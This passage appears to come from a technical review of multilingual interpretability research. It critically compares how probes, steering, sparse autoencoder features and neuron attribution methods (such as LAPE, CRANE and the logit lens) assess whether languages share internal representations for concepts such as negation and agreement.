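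Features that don't affect the model's output would also look interchangeable, because swapping them changes nothing. Bogdanov and Huang check for this by swapping in values from a different problem, which did more damage than values from the same problem in 12 of 14 comparisons. So at least some of the shared features affect the output and carry information about the problem. But when the researchers inspected the most consistently shared features, most were for the punctuation before an answer or for words such as "is" that introduce it. These features may reflect the format of an answer more than the reasoning behind it.

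### Whether Gemma had nothing left to gain

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that the new training did not help Gemma because its languages already shared about 90% of their active features. This could explain why the share did not increase, but not why the swaps became more harmful. The KL divergence per feature rose at all 16 layers, by a factor of 1.4 to 4.6. If the ordinary autoencoder had already captured all the common structure, we would expect little change.

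The original 90% is also doubtful evidence of shared reasoning. In the one Gemma layer where the researchers ran the control, values from a different problem did slightly less damage than values from the same problem (0.0081 against 0.0088). They attribute this to Gemma sharing about 90% of its features whatever the problem, which would make the high percentage poor evidence that the languages share anything specific to a problem.

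A difference in scale might explain the high percentage. Bogdanov and Huang trained the autoencoders on activations rescaled so that every number had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but used unscaled activations for the swaps. If some numbers in Gemma's activations are always large, they could switch on the same features for any text. The researchers repeated the swaps with rescaled activations at a few layers. This reversed the result at three of the four Llama and Phi layers, but at neither of the two Qwen layers. It produced no valid swaps for Gemma, so the difference in scale remains a possible explanation.

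### Probe transfer, steering and language distance

Rahbar's study concerns probes, so it provides little evidence about how often a feature is active or how similar the geometry of two languages is. As described earlier, he found that agreement probes transferred less well between more distant languages, while steering with the same directions showed no reliable trend. Both findings depend on how he handled the statistics.

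A probe's accuracy in its own language also fell as that language's average distance from the others increased (correlation −0.74), and the four languages whose probes failed were among the five most distant. Removing those four languages weakened the correlation between transfer and distance from −0.66 to −0.47 and reduced the share of variance that distance explains from 43% to 22%. With only 13 languages left, the 95% interval for this correlation ran from −0.77 to +0.18.

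Excluding the most distant languages removes failed probes but also narrows the range of distances, which tends to weaken a correlation even if every probe works. Failed probes therefore may not account for half the original relationship. The sample has no equally distant languages with working probes, so it can't be used to separate the two effects.

The number of training examples cannot explain the failures, since 16 of the 17 probes had 180 sentence pairs and the other, for Basque, had 163 and reached 75.5%. The Hindi probe's accuracy of 37.5% is significantly below chance. Rahbar suspects that the labels were reversed or that the probe read the wrong token. Leaving Hindi out barely changes the correlations.

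Rahbar measured the effect of steering by the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. On average, a direction from another language raised this difference by 2.85 more than a random direction did, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 17. A language's own direction raised it by 6.21 more.

The advantage over random directions appeared to shrink with distance, with a correlation of −0.22. The p-value of 0.0006 assumes that all 272 ordered pairs of languages are independent, but the pairs come from only 17 languages, and each language appears in 32 of them. A language that responds unusually strongly to steering would affect all 32 of its pairs.

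Rahbar therefore shuffled the languages instead of the pairs. He kept the table of steering effects fixed and, 10,000 times, randomly reassigned the language names in the table of distances and recalculated the correlation. The shuffled correlation was at least as strong as the original in 15.5% of cases. In the same test for probe transfer, none of the 10,000 shuffles matched the original decline.

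Seventeen languages may be too few to detect a modest decline in steering with distance, so a p-value of 0.155 is not evidence that steering works equally well at every distance. Boguraev and colleagues did find weaker transfer between syntactically distant languages when they swapped values along learned directions. Their regression allowed for differences between individual training and test languages, so it didn't treat the pairs as simply independent. Zhou and colleagues find that CKA also falls with syntactic distance (−0.64), but their regression treats 36 pairs drawn from nine languages as independent.

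A swap, like probe transfer, works only if plural and singular differ along the direction in the second language. Steering does not require this, so the difference between steering and swapping may be informative. The results would be consistent with each other if distant languages differ more in how they encode agreement than in how later layers respond to it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different models and sentences. Running probes, swaps and steering on the same languages and model would test it.

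### Measuring the gap between decoding and intervention

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, propose a measure of how far a model encodes something without researchers being able to act on it. Their representation–intervention gap is

$$\mathrm{RIG} = \hat{\pi} - \hat{\iota}$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is a probe's accuracy above chance and $\hat{\iota}$ is the effect of an intervention on a chosen task, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A concept that is easy to decode but hard to change would score close to 1. A negative score is also possible, for example when a probe is at chance but its direction still steers the output.

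The gap between $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{\iota}$ depends heavily on how researchers scale the intervention. Suppose $\hat{\pi}$ is 0.8 and steering achieves half of the greatest effect the researchers consider possible, so $\hat{\iota}$ is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3. Doubling the steering strength might raise $\hat{\iota}$ to 0.8 and close the gap without any change to the model. The gap can also be zero either when the probe and the intervention both work perfectly or when both fail completely, so the two numbers are more informative separately. To measure sharing between English and French, researchers would also have to test an English probe and an English edit in French.

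In a case study of Yami, an endangered Austronesian language of Taiwan, Hsieh and Lian compared how neurons in nine multilingual models activate on text in different languages. They did not train a probe. Yami's three nearest neighbours were Austronesian in every model. However, a language's distance from Yami correlated strongly with how much text is available in it (0.88 across 16 languages), and Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, which are not Austronesian, were about as close as the Austronesian languages. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect how little text in these languages the models have seen.

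Hsieh and Lian also intervened through further training rather than by changing activations. They trained the models on Yami and Chinese translations, updating at most 1% of the MLP neurons. These were either neurons that an existing method identifies as specific to a language or the same number chosen at random. In the cleanest comparison, using the language-specific neurons instead of random ones improved the translation score (BLEU, out of 100) by 0.29, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. All versions also updated the attention layers without restriction, which could have hidden a difference.

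The case study therefore shows only that one way of choosing neurons gave no detectable benefit despite similar activation patterns. It measures neither $\hat{\pi}$ nor $\hat{\iota}$ as the formula defines them, and it doesn't show that a probe can decode a concept that interventions cannot change.

Changing a model's activations along a single direction can switch the language it writes in. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) looked for the direction that most clearly separates English and Chinese activations in Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding this direction at layer 18 while the model processed English prompts made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same size. The added change was five times the typical difference between the languages, so this result shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the model normally relies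 on it at that layer. Removing the direction from early and middle layers had no effect on Chinese output, while removing it from the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%.

Even a large effect on a task can come from something other than the concept under study. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of multilingual reasoning, examines interventions that remove language information from a model's middle layers. These edits can raise accuracy on reasoning problems by making the model answer in English or Chinese. They would score well if accuracy were the measure of $\hat{\iota}$, but they would fail a user who needed the answer in another language.

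## Studies that set one method against another

Very few studies run a probe and an attribution method on the same model, concept and languages. The closest match appears to be *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which compares probe and attribution profiles for social stereotypes. It then removes selected sparse features and checks whether the effects recur across languages, social categories, models and sets of autoencoders. This design can separate information that a model merely contains from information that affects its output. But stereotypes differ between cultures, so they are a difficult test case for shared concepts. A weak effect in one language could mean that the model represents the stereotype separately there, or that texts in that language rarely express it.

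Brinkmann and colleagues also used both methods, but they applied attribution to the probe's output rather than the model's. Most other comparisons are between two probes, two rankings of neurons or two whole studies, which often differ in more than the method.

### Rankings that disagree about overlap

The choice of ranking alone can change how much two languages seem to share. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compares three ways of ranking neurons in multilingual models by their importance for an attribute. For the same language and attribute, the top 100 of 768 neurons in all three rankings had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance. But the rankings differed in how much overlap they showed between languages. Probeless, which ranks neurons without training a classifier, found many common neurons for some attributes, while a method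 based on a Gaussian probe rarely did.

The paper suggests this may be a weakness of the Gaussian method. It could also happen if many neurons carry the same information. Suppose 100 neurons encode plural equally well in English and French, and a method picks 10 of them for each language more or less arbitrarily. The two lists would share about one neuron, even though a probe trained on all 100 in English would work just as well in French.

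*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for this kind of redundancy. It trained probes on synthetic English data to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. On syntactic tests in other languages, the probes generally matched or beat the model's own sentence probabilities. Probes trained on small random subsets of neurons also detected part of the signal, though less than probes trained on carefully selected subsets of the same size. A concept spread this widely across neurons could transfer well between languages and still produce different lists of top neurons.

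### The conflict over negation

The steering study by Nguyen and colleagues seems to disagree with an earlier study by Brinkmann and colleagues about whether languages share a representation of negation. Nguyen and colleagues say the earlier study found only weak sharing between languages for this concept. But in their text, Brinkmann and colleagues mention negative polarity only as an exception to their finding that Llama and Aya have similar amounts of overlap.

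Nguyen and colleagues generated 350 sentence pairs in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A typical pair is "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". They trained logistic regression probes on the activation at the verb or at the last token. No verb appeared in both the training and the test data. Probes in the middle layers reached perfect accuracy in the language they were trained on and transferred with high accuracy for most pairs of languages.

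The researchers then added a multiple of the mean difference between negated and affirmative activations while the model translated a sentence. They counted a translation as a success only if it changed polarity, stayed in the requested language, did not degenerate into repetition and kept the rest of its content. Depending on the model and language, the English direction added negation in 48–100% of cases and removed it in 77–99%. Random directions of the same size typically added negation in no cases and removed it in at most 8%.

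Transfer was weaker for some combinations. The French direction added negation to Vietnamese sentences in 45–81% of cases, and in Llama 3.1 8B it removed negation from English sentences only 43% of the time.

The direction seems to represent more than words such as "not". The models translated 44 negated Chinese sentences using English words such as "unwilling" or "dissatisfied". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 30 of these translations, for example from "unwilling" to "want".

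Nguyen and colleagues also measured how similar the directions from different languages are. In Gemma 3 4B, the average cosine similarity was 0.96, but a single number in the activation accounted for 86–93% of each direction's squared length. Without it, the similarity fell to 0.64, while success rates changed by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. In the notation used earlier, this number has a very large $\delta_i$ but almost no effect on polarity, so comparing the raw directions would have made the languages look nearly identical for a reason that has little to do with negation.

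The steering results are less informative about how the models normally process negation. Adding the mean difference once would turn an average affirmative activation into an average negated one, but the researchers added it two, four or six times. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the English direction added negation to 9% of English sentences at strength 2 and to 97% at strength 4. At the layer tested in Qwen3.5 9B, the figure was already 95% at strength 2.

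### What could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Brinkmann and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B | Six instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B |
| Languages | Up to 23 | Four, plus four more for steering |
| Sentences and labels | Natural sentences with grammatical annotations | Synthetic pairs that differ only in negation |
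| Layer | 16 | Chosen for each model by steering success |
| Token position | Sum over all tokens | The verb or the last token |
| Units | Top 32 sparse features per language | Whole directions and single sparse features |
| What they measured | Effect on a probe | Probe accuracy and the polarity of translations |

The choice of units could by itself explain the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues looked for one sparse feature per model that controls negation. The feature they chose in Gemma 3 4B added or removed negation in at least 91% of cases in each of the four languages, and it was active mainly on words such as "not", "không" and "pas". A model can have a powerful shared feature like this and still show very little overlap between languages. If two languages' lists of 32 features have only this feature in common, their intersection over union is 1/63, or 1.6%.

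Pooling could also hide a shared representation. Suppose negation shifts the activation at one token by 5 along some direction, and every token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe at that token would be right 99% of the time. Summing the activations over 30 tokens would raise the noise's standard deviation to about 5.5 and lower the accuracy to 68%. The probe would then rely more on whatever else tends to accompany negation in the training sentences, which may differ between languages. This problem particularly affects negation because a sentence often contains only one negated verb but several words marked for number.

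The labels may not match across languages. A label for negative polarity can apply to a separate word in one language and to a verb form in another. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by allowing only one type of verbal negation per language, so their results cover a narrower concept.

The choice of layer may also explain the different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the ten highest-ranked sparse features worked well only at layers 4 and 13, while Brinkmann and colleagues analysed layer 16 of Llama 3. The difference between the two Llama versions probably matters less, but it may still contribute. Llama 3.1 had some of the weakest results in the newer study. Its selected feature removed negation from only 57% of Vietnamese sentences.

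Researchers could compare the two methods directly by training probes and running attribution on the same sentence pairs in one model. Translation into English is convenient because the same target metric can be used for every source language. For negation, the metric after "We will" could be the logit of "not" minus the logit of "finish". The researchers would score the sparse features at the source verb by their effect on this metric and compare the top features for French, Vietnamese and Chinese. As a baseline, they would need to measure the overlap with the top features for a different concept, such as tense.

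They could then change one part of the design at a time, by summing over tokens, using annotated natural sentences or moving to layer 16. If the overlap fell only when they summed over tokens, pooling would explain the conflict. If the overlap was low even at the verb, but the English direction still changed the translations, negation would have a common causal role across the languages even though they shared few units for it. Nguyen and colleagues did not run gradient-based attribution, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

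### Neurons for particular languages

Other researchers compare attribution with activation statistics to find neurons that support a particular language. The usual activation method, LAPE, comes from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). For each neuron, it measures the fraction of tokens in language $k$ for which the activation is above zero, $p_k$. It rescales these fractions to add up to 1, giving $p'_k$, and calculates their entropy:

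$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the original method selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after excluding those that are rarely active in any language. A neuron that is active on 30% of English tokens but only 1% each of Chinese and Vietnamese tokens has an entropy of 0.28, compared with 1.10 if it were equally active in all three languages. A neuron that two languages share can still be selected. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the more cautious term "language-associated" for such neurons.

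LAPE ignores how strongly a neuron is active. A neuron with the value 1 on every English token and 5 on every Chinese token separates the two languages perfectly, yet it has the highest possible entropy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for neurons whose whole distribution of activations differs between languages.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) select neurons by their contribution to the model's output. They use relevance propagation to score every MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B on many texts in each language. They then calculate the kurtosis of each neuron's scores, which is high when a few scores are far from the average. They assign a neuron to the English set if its kurtosis is high on English text and low on text in the other languages.

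To compare CRANE with LAPE, they set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They also masked random sets of the same size. Their selectivity score, LangSpec-F1, combines two quantities:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

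$S_{\text{target}}$ is the original accuracy in the target language, $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the drop in that accuracy, and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the largest drop in any other language. Improvements count as zero. For example, masking CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3% and English accuracy by 10.6 points. This gives $P = 0.58$, $R = 0.40$ and a score of 0.47.

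| Neurons masked | Drop in English (points) | Drop in Chinese | Drop in Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.47 |
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.00 |
| Random, English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
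| Random, Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

Le and Li state that CRANE is consistently more selective than both alternatives. Their figures contradict this for Chinese, where random masking scored 0.15 and CRANE 0.08. CRANE's Chinese neurons affected Vietnamese more than twice as much as they affected Chinese. CRANE and random masking differ by only 1.5 points of Chinese accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between random sets.

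The English and Vietnamese neuron sets had large effects but were not very selective. All three tests offer four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. Llama-2's original accuracy was 45.8% in English, 34.7% in Chinese and 37.2% in Vietnamese. Masking the English neurons cut the model's margin above guessing by 53% in English, but by 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese.

LangSpec-F1 is also hard to compare between languages, for the same reason. A set that reduced accuracy in Chinese to chance and left the other languages intact would score 0.44, while the equivalent set for English would score 0.62. The score also depends heavily on how far accuracy drops. LAPE's Chinese set lowered accuracy only in Chinese, which makes it perfectly selective by the formula for $P$, but it scored 0.03 because the drop was so small.

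LAPE's neurons might matter more for writing in a language than for answering multiple-choice questions, which requires only a letter. Le and Li therefore also had GPT-4o grade longer answers. LAPE's scores stayed low, at 0.11 for English and 0 for the other languages. CRANE now scored 0.46 for Chinese, well above random masking at 0.14, but only 0.13 for Vietnamese, which had been its best language. These scores are weak evidence because the original model's answers averaged only 1.9 to 3.2 out of 10. Still, the reversal shows that how selective a set of neurons is can depend on the task.

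### What the comparison leaves open

The results do not show whether attribution was responsible for CRANE's larger effects, because CRANE and LAPE also summarise their measurements differently. CRANE uses kurtosis, which ignores the average size of a neuron's contribution. If a neuron makes a large contribution to every Chinese text, with normally distributed variation, its kurtosis is 3. If it makes a tiny contribution to one text in a hundred and none to the rest, its kurtosis is 98. CRANE could therefore miss the neurons that matter most consistently for Chinese. Calculating the kurtosis of activations, or the average size of relevance scores, would help separate the effect of the measurement from that of the summary. Le and Li acknowledge that other statistics might capture different aspects of language specialisation.

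*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares two methods more directly, ranking neurons either by the strength of their activation or by gradient times activation, which is the attribution patching formula with a replacement value of zero and the sign reversed. The rankings diverged because a neuron can be very active in a language without affecting the model's predictions. Removing the top neurons by gradient times activation had a reliably selective effect only for Chinese, but ranking by activation strength reversed the asymmetry between Chinese and English. Using multiple-choice questions, Le and Li found Chinese the hardest of their three languages to isolate. Whether a language seems to have its own neurons therefore depends on how researchers rank and test them.

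None of these experiments isolates a concept such as plural or negation. CRANE doesn't use minimal pairs, so a neuron in its English set could help the model recognise English words, represent plural or answer exam questions. The damage to other languages suggests that some of these neurons matter in several languages, and random masking shows that the number of neurons alone doesn't explain the damage. But the neurons might be important for processing any text. A useful control would be to mask neurons with equally large contributions but no language preference.

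As with other kinds of overlap, neurons that a model needs for several languages may still represent different things in each language. If the model needs some neurons only for Chinese, they might just convert a shared plural signal into Chinese words.

### Whether models work through English

A related dispute is whether multilingual models process other languages through English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested whether different ways of reading a model's intermediate activations give the same answer, using up to 12 models and up to 27 languages.

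One method is a geometric probe. For each layer, the researchers fit a normal distribution to the activations for each language. They then use Bayes' rule to estimate which language a new activation $h$ most resembles:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\pi_\ell\,p(h \mid \ell)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p(h \mid k)}$$

where $p(h \mid \ell)$ is the density of the distribution for language $\ell$, and $\pi_\ell$ is the weight given to that language. This method uses no information about the words the model might produce.

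The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one. After the model's final normalisation, it multiplies the activation by the matrix $W_U$ that produces the logits:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

The lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If "dog" is more probable than "chien" while the model is processing French, this suggests English. When the researchers know the correct answer in each language, they add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin it. For open-ended text, they generate a short continuation from the intermediate activation and use a separate classifier to identify the continuation's language.

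Middle layers may store information in a form that the output matrix was not trained to decode. To address this, the tuned lens learns a linear map plus a constant for each layer, which together predict the final activation from that layer's activation. It then applies the output matrix to the prediction.

The three methods can give different results for the same activation. Suppose $h$ has two numbers. The first is usually near 3 in French text and −3 in English text, and the second adds twice its value to the logit of "dog" and its value to the logit of "chien". For $h = (3, 2)$, the geometric probe would classify the text as French with near certainty. The logits are 4 for "dog" and 2 for "chien", so the logit lens would give English a probability of 88%. Suppose later layers use the first number to raise the logit of "chien" by 4.5. A tuned lens that learned this would give "chien" a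 logit of 6.5 and French a probability of 92%.

Bayazit and colleagues found that the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric probe disagree in real models. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English considerably more probability in later layers than the other two methods, which usually favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the geometric probe was especially large in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model family they highlight, the logit lens and the geometric probe both gave English little probability.

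The geometric probe did assign many activations to English over a stretch of layers in Aya-23. In Apertus, when it did not choose the language of the question, it tended to choose a third language rather than English. Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 and Apertus through training and found that the geometric probe and the decoding method rarely agreed on the most likely language, from the first checkpoint to the last. Neither the subject of the questions nor instruction tuning made much difference.

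The methods disagree because they measure different things. The geometric probe depends on where activations for each language usually lie, while the logit lens depends on the vectors that produce output words. The logit lens applies these vectors as if the later layers would leave the activation unchanged. The tuned lens instead transforms the activation first, using a learned map that is the same for every input. Because that map is trained to predict the model's final output, the tuned lens may show the language the model is about to write, even if English played a part earlier.

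Gradient-based attribution would instead pass the output vectors back through the actual later layers for each input. Bayazit and colleagues did not test this method or intervene on the activations. They make no claim about which readout is right, because there is no independent record of a model's "internal language". One possible test would be to remove the part of a middle-layer activation that favours "dog" over "chien" in French text. If the model then became worse at choosing the correct French noun, and removing a random part of the same size had no such effect, that would be evidence that the model uses the English-leaning signal.

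These readouts measure language identity, so they don't establish whether concepts are shared. The logit lens could rank "dog" above its translations because a shared representation of the animal happens to lie closer to the English word's output vector. The geometric probe could fail to distinguish French from English because their activations have the same average, even if the two languages encode plural along separate directions.

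The table puts these comparisons next to two from earlier sections:

| Study | Methods compared | Concept or language identity | Agreement or divergence | Intervention check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues | Overlap of features attributed to probes; probe transfer and steering | Concept: negation | Apparent divergence, but most of the design also differs | Steering, in the newer study only |
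| Nguyen and colleagues alone | Probe transfer; steering | Concept: negation | Both transfer for most language pairs, but probes work at more layers | Steering with directions and single features |
| Rahbar | Probe transfer; steering | Concept: subject–verb agreement | Divergence: directions from failed probes still steer | Steering, compared with random directions |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Probe weights; output gradient | Concept: truth | Divergence: 12 of the top 100 features in common | Removal of features |
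| Le and Li | Relevance propagation with kurtosis; activation frequency | Language identity | Divergence: CRANE has larger effects, but is less selective than random masking for Chinese questions | Masking of neurons |
| *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* | Gradient times activation; activation strength | Language identity | Divergence: the asymmetry between Chinese and English flips | Removal of neurons |
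| Bayazit and colleagues | Geometric probe; logit lens; tuned lens | Language identity | Divergence, especially over the role of English | None |
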